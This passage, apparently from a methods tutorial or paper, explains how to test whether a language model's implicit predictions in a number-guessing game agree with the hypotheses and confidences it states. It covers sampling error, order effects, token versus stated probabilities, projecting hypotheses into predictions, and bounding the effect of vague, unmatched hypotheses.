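For p = 0.45, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 replies, 0.05 with 100 and 0.025 with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many replies. A rough 95 percent interval extends two standard errors either way, so 45 "yes" answers out of 100 are compatible with a p anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.55. Bazigaran and Sohn averaged over 10 trials, which is coarse for a single estimate but reasonable for averages over many estimates.

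When a count is 0, the formula gives a misleading standard error of 0, since zero "yes" answers out of 100 are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.03. For the next number, most of the 44 other even numbers would appear at most once in 100 replies, so only the probabilities of the groups are worth estimating.

Models that reason before answering need repeated sampling even when their token probabilities are available. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes "yes" or "no", so the token probability is close to 0 or 1, but another run may reach the opposite answer. The model's overall probability of answering "yes" is an average over all the reasoning it might produce, and one run gives only one term of that average.

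### Whether to ask for the rule first

If both questions were in one chat, which would take less compute, the model would read its first answer before giving its second. After writing "powers of two", it might reject 10 only to match that answer. The comparison would then show consistency that came from asking the first question.

There is some indirect evidence that a rule in the prompt changes how a model uses its examples. In *Watch and Learn* (2026), researchers trained a model on visual puzzles with worked examples, then trained the same model again, changing only the prompts so that they also stated the rule. Shuffling the answers in the worked examples affected this second version less, which suggests that it had learned to read the rule and rely less on the examples. However, the researchers supplied that rule and trained the model with it, so the effect may be different when a model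 has just written its own rule.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models which stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. This may be because the answers follow the stated rule, but stronger models could also be better at both tasks.

Asking for the rule after the predictions prevents the stated rule from influencing them, but a model that can see its own answers may look for a rule that fits them instead of reporting one it had used. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), models filled in missing words in an artificial language before the researchers asked them how they had decided. GPT-4o recognised that the language had a regular pattern in 6 of 15 runs under one condition and 2 of 15 under another, and it never correctly identified the regular ending.

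Experimenters can deal with order effects in three ways:

- **Separate contexts.** The list and each prediction come from different chats, so neither can influence the other. This is the best default. Its cost is that random variation between chats adds to the disagreement.
- **The same context in both orders.** Half the chats begin with the rule and half with the item. The first answers are as clean as those from separate contexts, and the second answers show how large the order effect is. If 10 gets 0.45 when it comes first and 0.15 after the rule, stating the rule has moved the prediction by 0.30. Averaging the two orders would only blur this.
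- **A branched context.** The experimenter copies a conversation at some point, then asks for the rule in one copy and about one number in each of the others.

If the shared part of a branched context contains only the examples, branching is the same as using separate contexts. Branching becomes useful when the shared part is long or was randomly sampled, such as a passage of the model's reasoning. Both answers then build on the same reasoning, so a mismatch can't arise because the model reasoned differently in separate chats. However, the reasoning will often name a rule, and the predictions after it are then no longer implicit.

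### What a token probability measures

Even an exact measurement of the probability of the token "yes" may not give the probability that 10 fits. Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities describe what to answer, not how likely an event is. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, someone who wants to guess correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time. Training models to follow instructions and rewarding them for good answers pushes them to do the same. An ideal model of this kind would give the word "heads" a probability near 1 rather than 0.7. If asked for the probability of heads, the same model should write "0.7".

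On this view, researchers who find that token probabilities are overconfident have often mistaken one quantity for another. Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to state probabilities instead. They concede that current models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they think better training can fix this.

By this argument, a mismatch in the number game doesn't necessarily mean the model is inconsistent. Suppose a model's hypotheses imply that 10 has a 0.3 chance of fitting. Its best one-word answer is "no", so it could give "yes" a probability near 0. If this explains the mismatch, the readings should be on the same side of 0.5 as the probabilities implied by the list, but closer to 0 or 1. The invented reading of 0.45 for 10 doesn't fit this pattern, because it is closer to 0.5 than 0.3 is. Real models probably fall somewhere between matching the implied probabilities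 and always giving their best guess, since reward training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, as Wagner and Abend mention.

Hu and Levy argue for reading probabilities directly. A language model computes next-token probabilities whatever the task, so reading them doesn't depend on the model's ability to report anything. Asking the model a question about language tests both whether it has the relevant knowledge and whether it can express that knowledge in an answer.

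Hu and Levy compared direct readings of the models' probabilities with three kinds of question on four tasks, using six models from 2023 or earlier. In one task, they directly compared the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also asked the models whether each was a good English sentence and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The direct method was the most accurate in nearly every case. The two methods generally agreed less as the questions and tasks moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They did not test chat models such as GPT-4, or prompts that included worked examples.

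Wagner and Abend disagree with Hu and Levy most clearly about an example from Hu and Levy's paper, in which a model either continues the text "The keys to the cabinet" or answers a question about which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy write that a model that answered the question perfectly would give each of "is" and "are" the same probability in its answer as in its continuation. Wagner and Abend reply that the continuation should reflect how often each word follows in real text, whereas the answer should be "are" with near certainty if "are" is more common. They therefore don't consider the gap between the two methods a defect in the model. Their objection is a strong reason not to treat different probabilities as an error, but it doesn't explain why a question would lead a model to prefer the wrong sentence.

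Direct readings also have limits. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain that a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on its grammar. GPT-2, for example, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu and colleagues recommend comparing sentences that differ as little as possible except in grammar. A similar problem could affect the next-number reading, because some numbers are more common in text. Comparing the probability of 10 after these four examples with its probability after other examples would help to separate the effect of the examples from how common 10 is in general.

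The dispute affects the readouts differently:

- **Yes or no.** Wagner and Abend's argument applies in full, and counting sampled answers doesn't avoid it, since the counts estimate the same probabilities. Hu and Levy's case doesn't rescue this readout either, because they class yes-or-no questions among the indirect methods.
- **The next number.** The argument applies if the prompt asks the model to guess the number. Under "powers of two", all six members are equally likely, and a model that wants to guess well could pick 32 every time. A prompt for the number the program prints is closer to a faithful report of an outcome, which is the case in which Wagner and Abend expect the two kinds of probability to match. A chat model may still treat it as a request to guess.

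Asking the model to state a probability for each number avoids the question of whether its probability of answering "yes" expresses a belief. The experimenter can ask "How likely is it that the program accepts 10?" and still get an implicit prediction, because the question doesn't ask for a rule. But the answer is another verbal statement of confidence, which may be a poor guide to how often the model would answer "yes". The probability of "yes" is the relevant quantity for predicting what the model will do, whether or not it expresses a belief, while the stated probability is the better candidate for measuring the model's estimate of how likely the program is to accept 10. Running the check with both shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

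## Turning stated hypotheses into predictions

In the running example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 for 32, 0.45 for 10 and 0.04 for 87. To tell whether these readings fit the invented list of hypotheses, the experimenter needs the figures that the list implies for the same numbers. Projection produces them in three steps: give each hypothesis a definite meaning, work out what it predicts for each item, and average those predictions with the stated confidences as weights. For membership, the formula is

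stated probability that y fits = Σₕ c(h) · 1[y in h]

where c(h) is the confidence in hypothesis h. "Powers of two" had a confidence of 0.70 and "even numbers" had 0.20. The number 32 belongs to both, so it gets 0.90, while 10 gets only the 0.20 from "even numbers".

In the question about the next number, the program was described as equally likely to pick any number it accepts. The confidence in each hypothesis is therefore split evenly among the numbers that fit it, six for "powers of two" and fifty for "even numbers".

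| Question | Item | Calculation | Stated predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it fit? | 32 | 0.70 + 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Would it fit? | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Would it fit? | 87 | none | 0 |
| Is it next? | Any power of two | 0.70 + 0.20 · 6/50 | 0.724 |
| Is it next? | Any other even number | 0.20 · 44/50 | 0.176 |
| Is it next? | Any odd number | none | 0 |

The next-number figures sum to 0.90 because the third entry, "numbers that come up in computing", is too vague to define a set, so its 0.10 stays unassigned.

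The averaging is simple arithmetic. Most mistakes happen in the first step, when a person or program has to determine which numbers fit a hypothesis stated in English.

### Matching hypotheses to a prepared list

The experimenter can write down some rules in advance, list the items that fit each one, and match the model's stated hypothesis to the closest rule. For example, "multiples of two" would be matched to "even numbers". This method takes little effort, and anyone can inspect the result.

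The typical error is matching a stated hypothesis to the wrong entry. "Even numbers up to 64" looks much like "even numbers", but it has 32 members instead of 50 and includes 46 but not 74. Matching it to the broader rule, which includes both, would lose a distinction that some of the held-out items are meant to test. Sometimes no entry matches the hypothesis. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) gives an example from Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. An earlier formal language designed for the game could not express "the majority of blocks is red", yet people learned this rule 30 to 40 percent of the time.

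Two people can check the matching by doing it independently and comparing their results. Where they differ, the experimenter can ask the model, in the chat that produced the list, whether 74 fits the disputed rule. The list is already recorded by then, so the question can't change it.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents on a visual version of Zendo, automates the matching. A language model translates each guess into a formal language, and software puts the guess and the true rule into a standard form and checks whether they are identical. If the translation fails, a language model judges whether the two rules are equivalent, which the paper calls the least reliable step. Translation failed for 1.8 to 6.3 percent of guesses, depending on the agent. Reporting that rate is good practice, but a low rate doesn't prove that the other translations were right, since a guess can be translated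 into a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

### Running a hypothesis as code

A language model can turn each hypothesis into a short program, which removes the need for a prepared list. For the number game, Ellis used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to translate each English hypothesis into Python. He then ran the program on every number from 1 to 100 and treated the numbers it accepted as the meaning of the hypothesis. Codex always output the most probable token, so that the same sentence would give the same program. Llama 2 70B, an open model that was presumably weaker, translated the hypotheses just as well, which suggests that rules this simple are not hard to translate.

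Code gives the same answer every time, covers all hundred numbers with almost no compute, and counts the members, which the next-number formula requires. But it can be faulty, or it can settle an ambiguity without anyone noticing. A common test for a power of two halves the number repeatedly and checks whether the result reaches 1, so it also accepts 1 itself. The membership predictions for 32, 10 and 87 stay the same, but "powers of two" now has seven members, and a seventh of its 0.70 moves to 1, which is odd. The next-number probability for the original six powers falls from 0.724 to 0.624, and the probability for odd numbers rises from 0 to 0.10. Neither version is clearly wrong, because people use the phrase both ways. Ellis acknowledges that English is usually imprecise and that translating it into Python only defers the problem.

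The first check is to run each program on 16, 8, 2 and 64. This can expose coding errors. For example, a program for "even numbers up to 64" that mistakenly tests for "less than 64" would reject 64. A correct program can also fail the check if the hypothesis itself excludes some of these numbers, as "powers of four" excludes 2 and 8. In that case the hypothesis and its confidence should stay unchanged, because repairing or deleting the hypothesis would make the model look more coherent than it was.

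Testing the examples can't catch a program that accepts too many numbers. If the code for "powers of two" accepted every even number, all four examples would still pass. Printing and reading the full list of members helps, as does comparing two independent translations on all hundred numbers.

### Having a model apply the rule

Some hypotheses are hard to put into code. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, built a shopping assistant that asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. A Python program can't generally compute whether a particular shampoo agrees with a customer's answer, so they asked a language model instead. A model can judge consistency in the same way by reading one hypothesis and one item and answering whether the item fits.

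Judges make mistakes even when the rule is clear. Liu and colleagues gave four models the correct rule to apply and told them not to "second-guess it". The rules specified which features of an item mattered and whether each had to be low, medium or high. A simple program that executed the rules scored 1.00 every time, but the models' accuracy without written reasoning ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 depending on the model, the type of rule and its wording. For example, on rules that required at least one of several conditions, Mistral Small scored 0.64 when the prompt listed the allowed levels, 0.97 when it used inequalities and 0.93 when it used ordinary sentences. Having the models reason in writing before answering raised accuracy to at least 0.98 in ten of the twelve combinations of model and rule type. In the other two, both with Gemma 2 27B, accuracy reached only 0.81 and 0.86.

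These judges did not see the examples that the rule was meant to explain. A judge that does see them can make a more damaging error by working out its own rule and answering from that. For example, if it sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 and is asked whether 10 fits "even numbers", it might say no because it has concluded that the rule is powers of two. If the judge is also the model being tested, its answers will then resemble the model's implicit predictions, and the comparison will find agreement that does not come from the stated hypotheses.

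The judge should therefore see only the rule and the number, in a fresh chat. A useful test is to include a rule that breaks the obvious pattern, such as "powers of two except 32", and ask about 32. A judge that answers yes is not applying the rule as written. For rules that can also run as code, comparing the judge's answers with the program's gives an error rate, which roughly indicates how far to trust the judge on the other rules.

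### Different words for the same rule

A list of hypotheses may contain both "powers of two" and "numbers of the form 2ⁿ". These count as one hypothesis if they pick out the same numbers from 1 to 100. Comparing hypotheses only on the held-out items isn't enough. For example, "even numbers" and "even numbers up to 64" both include 32 and 10 and exclude 87, but the first has more members, so the two give different next-number probabilities.

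If the model gave one wording 0.40 and the other 0.30, the merged hypothesis gets 0.70. Merging doesn't change the membership predictions, since both entries would have contributed to the same numbers. It does make lists from separate chats comparable, because a rule's total no longer depends on whether the model listed it once or split it into two entries. If the model gave each wording 0.70, though, it probably rated the same rule twice, and the merged hypothesis should get 0.70 rather than 1.40.

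### Systems that force predictions to follow from hypotheses

Projection also appears in systems that are meant to learn from examples, where it makes the predictions instead of checking them. These systems don't use a model's stated confidences. Ellis's system weights each hypothesis by a prior and by a likelihood that assumes strong sampling. The likelihood includes a small allowance for examples that don't fit the rule, so one odd example won't eliminate a hypothesis.

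In the system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, every hypothesis consists of an English description and a Python program. The prior depends on the description and favours short ones, while the likelihood depends on whether the program accepts the examples. A language model revises the hypotheses as the examples arrive one at a time. In one test, people who saw 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31 and 39 in that order settled on multiples of three and disregarded 31. When 31 came second and 33 third, they tended to settle on numbers around 30 instead. The system reproduced both patterns. "Multiples of three" can keep any weight after 31 only because the system allows for mislabelled examples. At the initial mislabelling rate of 1 percent, an example that doesn't fit a hypothesis divides its weight by 99. Without that allowance, the weight would drop to zero.

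Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, get predictions from hypotheses without using code. Their system keeps ten hypotheses as text, and Llama 3 70B applies each one to items whose correct labels are known. In the version that weights hypotheses, the weight depends on how well those predictions fit the labels, and by the end of training each wrong prediction divides it by 19. The system then takes a weighted vote on new items. In one task, the rule to discover was that a sequence of four integers belonged to a class if the sum of its digits was even. The weighted vote was right every time, while an unweighted vote among the final hypotheses of five separate runs was right 67.2 percent of the time, because wrong rules outvoted correct ones. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model on small artificial tasks, and they note that it is weak at arithmetic. This can distort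 the weights, since a correct rule loses weight if the model applies it badly.

The three weighting schemes would give very different predictions from the same two hypotheses. The next table applies them to "powers of two" and "even numbers" after the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64. For simplicity, the row for Ellis assumes equal priors and makes no allowance for errors, and the row for Piriyakulkij and colleagues uses exactly these two labels as the descriptions.

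| Source of the weights | Powers of two | Even numbers | Probability that 10 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidences | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ellis: size of the rule | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues: length of the description | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Zhang and colleagues: fit to the labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both rules accept all four examples, so a scheme that scores rules only by fit can't separate them. The formula that Piriyakulkij and colleagues give for number concepts doesn't favor rules that accept fewer numbers either. It ranks "even numbers" higher because that rule is one word shorter.

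Whatever weights such a system uses, its predictions are always consistent with its hypotheses, because it calculates them from the hypotheses. A consistency check tests whether a language model's predictions follow from its hypotheses when nothing forces them to. The model that wrote the list could give 10 any probability in another chat. The check can use only the first row of the table, because replacing the stated confidences with calculated weights would instead test whether the model's predictions match those of somebody's Bayesian model.

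Ellis's results come close to such a check. He also asked GPT-4 directly whether each number belonged, and its answers differed markedly from people's ratings, which his own system matched closely. But Codex had proposed the system's hypotheses, so the hypotheses and the direct answers came from different models.

Forcing a model's predictions to match its hypotheses doesn't make the hypotheses correct, either. *Playing ZendoWorld* tested an agent that tracks a set of weighted hypotheses, much as the system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues does. It predicted whether a new scene fitted the rule with 75.2 percent accuracy, the best of any agent tested, but it identified the rule in only 13.6 percent of games. This gap is possible because several wrong rules can agree with the right one about most scenes.

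### Choices that change the result

**Sampling assumptions.** The stated confidences already reflect whatever the model assumed about how the examples were drawn, so multiplying them by the strong-sampling likelihood would count the examples twice. In the running example, doing so would cut the probability for 10 from 0.20 to less than 0.0001. The next-number formula still divides by the number of members because this division applies to the next draw, not to the examples.

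**Fuzzy rules.** The formulas above treat a rule as strict, so a number either fits or doesn't. A fuzzy rule holds only most of the time, as "birds fly" does. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* compared the two in Zendo, a game with strict hidden rules, using a system that proposes rules in English and tests them. The fuzzy version had one error rate for scenes that fit the rule and another for scenes that don't. The system scored 6.55 out of 8 on new scenes with strict rules and 5.35 with fuzzy ones, but the fuzzy version matched people better. Its score was close to the human average of 5.26, and it explained 57 percent of the variation in people's accuracy across rules and types of scene, against 10 percent for the strict version.

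A language model might resemble people in this respect. Suppose each rule in the example is wrong 5 percent of the time, in both directions. The projected membership probabilities become 0.855 for 32, 0.225 for 10 and 0.045 for 87. The last figure is much closer to the model's reading of 0.04 than the strict projection of 0 is. A rate chosen after looking at the readings can remove a mismatch without explaining it, so it is better to fix the error rate first. The prompt for the list asked for the probability that the program accepts *exactly* the numbers that fit, so a strict interpretation is the default. A hypothesis worded as "mostly even numbers" would need a fuzzy interpretation.

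When a model's stated confidences sum to less than 1, the experimenter can leave the remainder unassigned or rescale the confidences. Rescaling 0.70 and 0.20 to sum to 1 would give 32 a probability of 1 and 10 a probability of 0.22. This divides the missing 0.10 between the two clear rules in proportion to their confidences, but nothing in the model's answer supports that division.

If a model gives 0.70 to "powers of two" and 0.90 to "even numbers", the total may exceed 1 because the model used the looser reading of "even numbers". Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the two rules 0.44 and 0.56, so 10 gets 0.56. Under the looser reading, only 0.20 remains for rules that contain other even numbers, and 10 gets 0.20 if all of that goes to the full set of even numbers. This difference is large enough to change whether the model passes the check, so repeating the question with clearer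 wording is better than guessing which reading the model used.

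## Accounting for hypotheses that yield no predictions

In the running example, the projection left 0.10 of the model's confidence unassigned because "numbers that come up in computing" is too vague to yield predictions. This 0.10 is the *unmatched mass*, u, which would also include any confidence the model assigned to no hypothesis. Unmatched mass comes from the list of hypotheses, so it is distinct from off-format mass, which comes from the readings of the model's predictions.

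An experimenter can divide the 0.10 among the clear rules, spread it over all the numbers or leave it open. Even in this small example, the choice changes the distance between the stated and implicit next-number predictions, which is 0.204 under the first treatment, 0.130 under the second, and between 0.124 and 0.224 under the third.

### Where unmatched mass comes from

Some unmatched mass comes from clear rules that the experimenter's method can't turn into predictions, and some comes from the model's uncertainty about what the rule is.

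| Source | Example | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Valid rule missing from the prepared list | "Powers of two except 32" | The method |
| Compound rule | "Even numbers up to 64", when the list has only single properties | The method |
| Failed translation | A program that crashes | The method |
| Vague text | "Numbers that come up in computing" | Either |
| Confidences that sum to less than 1 | 0.70 and 0.20, with nothing else listed | Either |
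| "Something else" | "Something else: 0.10" | The model's uncertainty |

A prepared list of hypotheses can lack a simple rule. Bazigaran and Sohn, for instance, built their Bayesian model from mathematical rules and all the intervals between 1 and 100. A list of only those two kinds contains "even numbers" and "1 to 64" but not "even numbers up to 64". A language model that states this rule has made a definite prediction about 74, so counting its confidence in the rule as unmatched would mistake the experimenter's omission for uncertainty in the model. It is better to add the missing rule or repair the program before calculating anything. Neither fix applies when a model gives 0.10 to "something else", because that answer specifies no rule.

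Vague text is harder to classify. It may be a poor description of a definite set of numbers, or there may be no definite set behind it. As with disputed matches, it can help to ask a follow-up question in several copies of the original chat, in this case whether 10 and 24 fit the computing entry. Consistent answers suggest that the entry has a definite meaning, which the experimenter can then use in the projection. A vague entry can also be clear about some numbers. Almost anyone would agree that 32 comes up in computing, so the 0.10 could reasonably count towards 32 even if it stays open for 10. The calculations below nevertheless treat the entry as open for every number.

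When a model's confidences sum to 0.90, the missing 0.10 may be an arithmetic error or a deliberate gap. To find out which, researchers can repeat the prompt with a reminder that the confidences must sum to 1 and that "something else" is an available option.

### Renormalising, using a default or leaving it open

**Renormalising** drops the unmatched text and divides the remaining predictions by 1 − u, which is how 10 got a probability of 0.22. This assumes that the unmatched hypotheses would, on average, have made the same predictions as the matched ones. *Are We Typical?* (2007), which reviews how to test theories with Bayesian probabilities, explains that the probabilities are "relative rather than absolute" if the set of theories is incomplete. The 0.22 is therefore the probability that 10 fits if one of the two clear rules is right, whereas the model's direct answer about 10 doesn't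 assume this.

Ellis also renormalises, in his case over the rules his system proposes. He considers this a good approximation as long as those rules account for much of the posterior probability. By the same reasoning, renormalising does little harm when u is 0.01 but a lot when u is 0.40.

**A default distribution** replaces the unmatched text with a standard guess. Ellis handles examples that don't fit a rule in a similar way, assuming that a number comes from the rule with probability 1 − ε and from anywhere between 1 and 100 with probability ε. Replacing ε with u adds 0.001 to every number's next-number probability. The totals become 0.730 for powers of two, 0.220 for other even numbers and 0.050 for odd numbers.

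This assumes that the unmatched text gives no information about which numbers are likely. That is reasonable for "something else" but a poor assumption for "numbers that come up in computing", which surely favours 32 over 87. Membership questions also require choosing what the default stands for. The number 10 gains the full 0.10 if the default stands for the rule "any number from 1 to 100", but 0.05 if it stands for complete ignorance, with each number as likely to fit as not.

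**Leaving it open** means reporting every value that some reading of the unmatched text could produce. Statisticians do the same with missing survey answers. If 20 percent of a sample say yes, 70 percent say no and 10 percent don't reply, the share who would say yes lies between 20 and 30 percent. Such a quantity is *partially identified*, meaning the data are compatible with more than one value.

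In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues for reporting ranges like these. He says researchers often reach an exact figure only through assumptions they can't defend, and calls the result "incredible certitude". Weaker assumptions give a less precise answer that more people can accept. The usual complaint is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says the statistician Cochran tried worst-case ranges for missing survey data in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often very conservative. In the consistency check, the range for a membership probability is only as wide as u, so this complaint matters little when u is small.

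More data won't narrow the range. Collecting a hundred more lists would give a better estimate of how much confidence the model assigns to vague text, but it wouldn't show what the text means. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) emphasises that problems of this kind are distinct from sampling error.

### Deriving the bounds

For membership, let m be the total confidence in the matched hypotheses that contain an item. Each unmatched hypothesis either contains the item, and would add its whole confidence, or doesn't, and would add nothing. A fuzzy rule would add something in between. All the unmatched hypotheses together therefore add at least 0 and at most u:

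m ≤ stated probability that the item fits ≤ m + u

Both ends are possible, since the unmatched hypotheses might all exclude the item or all contain it.

For the next item, let S(y) be the probability that the matched hypotheses give to item y, without any rescaling, so that S sums to 1 − u. Let P(y) be the implicit prediction, which sums to 1. Any reading of the unmatched text adds some amount R(y), never negative, to each item, and these amounts sum to u. The complete stated predictive is Q = S + R. The total variation distance between Q and P is the total amount by which Q exceeds P, counting only the items where it does:

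distance = Σ max(0, Q(y) − P(y))

**The smallest distance is Σ max(0, S(y) − P(y)).** Adding R can't lower Q on any item, so the distance can't be smaller than this. It reaches this minimum when the unmatched mass is placed only on items where S is less than P, and never exceeds the shortfall on any of them. There is always enough room to do this, because P sums to 1 and S sums to 1 − u, so the total shortfall equals u plus the total excess and is therefore at least u.

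The largest distance comes from placing all of u on a single item. Any other way of dividing u is a weighted average of these single-item placements. The distance from P to an average of several distributions is never more than the average of their separate distances, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The experimenter can therefore find the maximum by trying each item. If S already equals or exceeds P on some item, placing u there gives a distance equal to the smallest distance plus u. Such an item exists whenever the smallest distance is above zero, so the range is then exactly u wide.

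### The bounds in the example

With u = 0.10, the stated probability that 10 fits lies between 0.20 and 0.30. The model's implicit prediction is 0.45, which is at least 0.15 higher whatever "numbers that come up in computing" means. The implicit predictions for 32 and 87 fall within their ranges.

| | 32 fits | 10 fits | 87 fits | Distance for the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit prediction | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.04 | – |
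| Stated, renormalised | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.204 |
| Stated, with a default | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.130 |
| Stated, left open | 0.90 to 1 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.124 to 0.224 |

The default row assumes complete ignorance for membership and an even spread for the next number.

For the next number, the calculation treats the three classes as items. The matched hypotheses give 0.724 to powers of two, 0.176 to other even numbers and 0 to odd numbers, while the implicit predictions are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The hypotheses exceed the implicit predictions only for powers of two, so the smallest distance is 0.724 − 0.60 = 0.124. The largest is 0.824 − 0.60 = 0.224, which results from placing the unmatched 0.10 on powers of two. Placing it on either of the other classes leaves the distance at 0.124.

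The upper end is realistic. It comes from reading "numbers that come up in computing" as "powers of two", which is probably what many people would guess. The lower end is slightly too generous to the model, because a strict rule that fits the examples must contain 16, 8, 2 and 64, so it can't exclude every power of two. Requiring the unmatched rule to fit the examples raises the minimum only to 0.128.

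Renormalising and using a default each give one point inside the range. Someone who saw only 0.130 or only 0.204 couldn't tell how much of it came from the model's answers and how much from the experimenter's choice.

### How published studies treat free text

One way to avoid unmatched text is to restrict the format of the rules. Liu and colleagues required each rule to be either a set of lines, each naming a feature and its allowed levels, or the single word "NONE". A program could then execute every rule in that format. But the format can't express a rule such as "the first feature is higher than the second", and it has no place to report confidence in some other rule. This makes u zero by design, even if the model is uncertain.

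Forced classification can have the same effect after the model has answered. *STEMVerse* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting text into academic specialties. The prompt offers the label "Others" for text that does not clearly belong to any scientific category, but it also tells the classifier to infer the most likely meaning of vague text and never to answer "unable to judge". A classifier that followed the second instruction would probably label the computing entry "powers of two". The report would then show a distance of 0.224 and no unmatched mass.

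In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to interpret much less orderly text. Five language models chose experiments over a series of rounds, for example by picking a ligand, a solvent and a temperature for a chemical reaction. GPT-5-mini then extracted hypotheses from their written reasoning. It labelled each hypothesis by whether the model wanted to exploit, explore or avoid an option, or as "other" if none of these clearly fitted. It could handle phrases such as "electron-rich ligands" because it replaced them with every ligand on the list that had the property.

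The extraction covered single options such as "temperature 120" but not combinations such as "fluoride at temperature 120", so it missed effects that depended on a combination. A claim that temperature and aromatic compounds were inversely related could be classed as "other". Akke and colleagues acknowledge that many hypotheses were hard to categorise and list this among the biases of their method. Missing these effects is a fault of the method, since the model had made a definite claim.

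The same study used a stricter procedure for the models' beliefs about which option was best. GPT-5-mini read the reasoning and divided a probability of 1 among the options, spreading it out when the reasoning expressed uncertainty. If the total was within 5 percent of 1, the researchers adjusted the figures to sum to 1, which is sensible for small errors. Otherwise, they asked again. But because there was no "can't tell" option, GPT-5-mini had to assign probabilities for temperature even when the reasoning never mentioned it, and in practice those probabilities are a default distribution that GPT-5-mini chose.

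Other researchers derive the categories from the text. Lin and Sie (2026), in *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, gave two models different amounts of a paper's text and collected 200 attempts per condition to reconstruct its method. They clustered the attempts from all conditions together so that the distributions used the same categories and could be compared. One clustering algorithm assigned every attempt to one of 15 clusters. Another could set outliers aside as noise, and Lin and Sie also advise treating an isolated cluster of failed, meaningless attempts as noise. An experimenter who clusters sampled hypotheses this way should count the noise in u.

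Sorting hypotheses into shared categories does not produce predictions from them. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that requires every sentence to belong to exactly one category and allows new categories where needed. Under those instructions, every hypothesis would have a category, and "Numbers that come up in computing" could have one to itself, but that category would still yield no prediction about 10.

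*Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) mapped each label that an AI agent invented for a collection of texts to the closest reference category or to none, and counted every text under an unmapped label as an error. Some unmapped labels merged several categories, such as "bugs, crashes & performance", and others were catch-alls, such as "general criticism & complaints". The distinction matters for the number game because a merged entry like "squares or powers of two" still defines a set, while a catch-all doesn't.

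The number of unmapped labels was a poor predictor of accuracy. In three runs on one task, accuracy was 0.296 with 8 of 12 labels unmapped, 0.134 with 6 of 11, and 0.195 with 4 of 10, so the run with the most unmapped labels was the most accurate. Unmatched hypotheses should likewise be weighted by their confidence rather than counted, because one vague hypothesis at 0.40 does more harm than four at 0.01.

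Even a good "none" category includes some items that don't belong there and misses others that do. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a classifier sorted 5,500 requests to a virtual assistant, of which 1,000 belonged to no category. It correctly rejected 891 of the 1,000 and wrongly rejected 96 of the other 4,500. The total rejected, 987, was close to the correct 1,000, even though 205 of the decisions to accept or reject a request were wrong. The value of u can therefore be plausible even when the wrong hypotheses are counted in it, so a person should read the unmatched entries.

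Even when every hypothesis has a match, the matches also need checking, because a match may capture only part of a hypothesis's meaning. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) reports that every category from one evaluation tool matched at least one concept from another, although the matching model could return no match. Reporting this coverage is good practice, but it doesn't show how completely each concept captures the category.

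### Reporting u, and when it is too large

Reports should give u beside every distance between stated and implicit predictions, and split u into the part due to faults of the method and the part due to uncertainty that the model expressed. The entry for the example would read "distance 0.124 to 0.224, u = 0.10, all from one vague hypothesis". If a single figure is necessary, the lower end of the range is the safest evidence of disagreement, because no interpretation of the unmatched text can make the distance smaller than that.

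A claim of disagreement requires the lower end of the range to exceed the noise floor, and a claim of agreement requires the upper end to fall below it. If the noise floor lies inside the range, the unmatched mass u is too large to support either claim. Agreement is therefore particularly hard to show. The implicit prediction for 32 is compatible with the list, but it could still differ from the stated value by up to 0.07, since that value might be as low as 0.90. With three next-number classes, the upper end is always at least two-thirds of u, so agreement to within 0.05 can't be shown when u is 0.10.

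The predictions can still disagree with the stated hypotheses when u is larger, but only up to a point. Suppose the model moved confidence from "powers of two" to the computing entry and kept "even numbers" at 0.20. The smallest next-number distance would reach zero at u = 0.224, and at u = 0.25 the range for 10 would include the implicit 0.45. Above u = 0.25, none of the predictions in the example could show an inconsistency, even before allowing for noise.

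At that stage, researchers should improve the list, by asking for more precise wording or interpreting more of the entries, rather than choose a treatment that yields a single number. If that fails, they should leave the case out and report the omission. Akke and colleagues excluded one of their seven datasets from their analysis of beliefs because the models' hypotheses were too broad to measure with confidence. The task in that dataset was to mix up to four metals in varying proportions.

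## Measuring the disagreement and deciding whether it is real

In the running example, the distance between the stated and implicit next-number predictions is between 0.124 and 0.224. This could be a real disagreement or just the usual variation between chats. To keep the arithmetic short, most of the calculations below use the renormalised stated probabilities, which are 0.804 for powers of two, 0.196 for other even numbers and 0 for odd numbers. The corresponding implicit probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

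### Measures of distance

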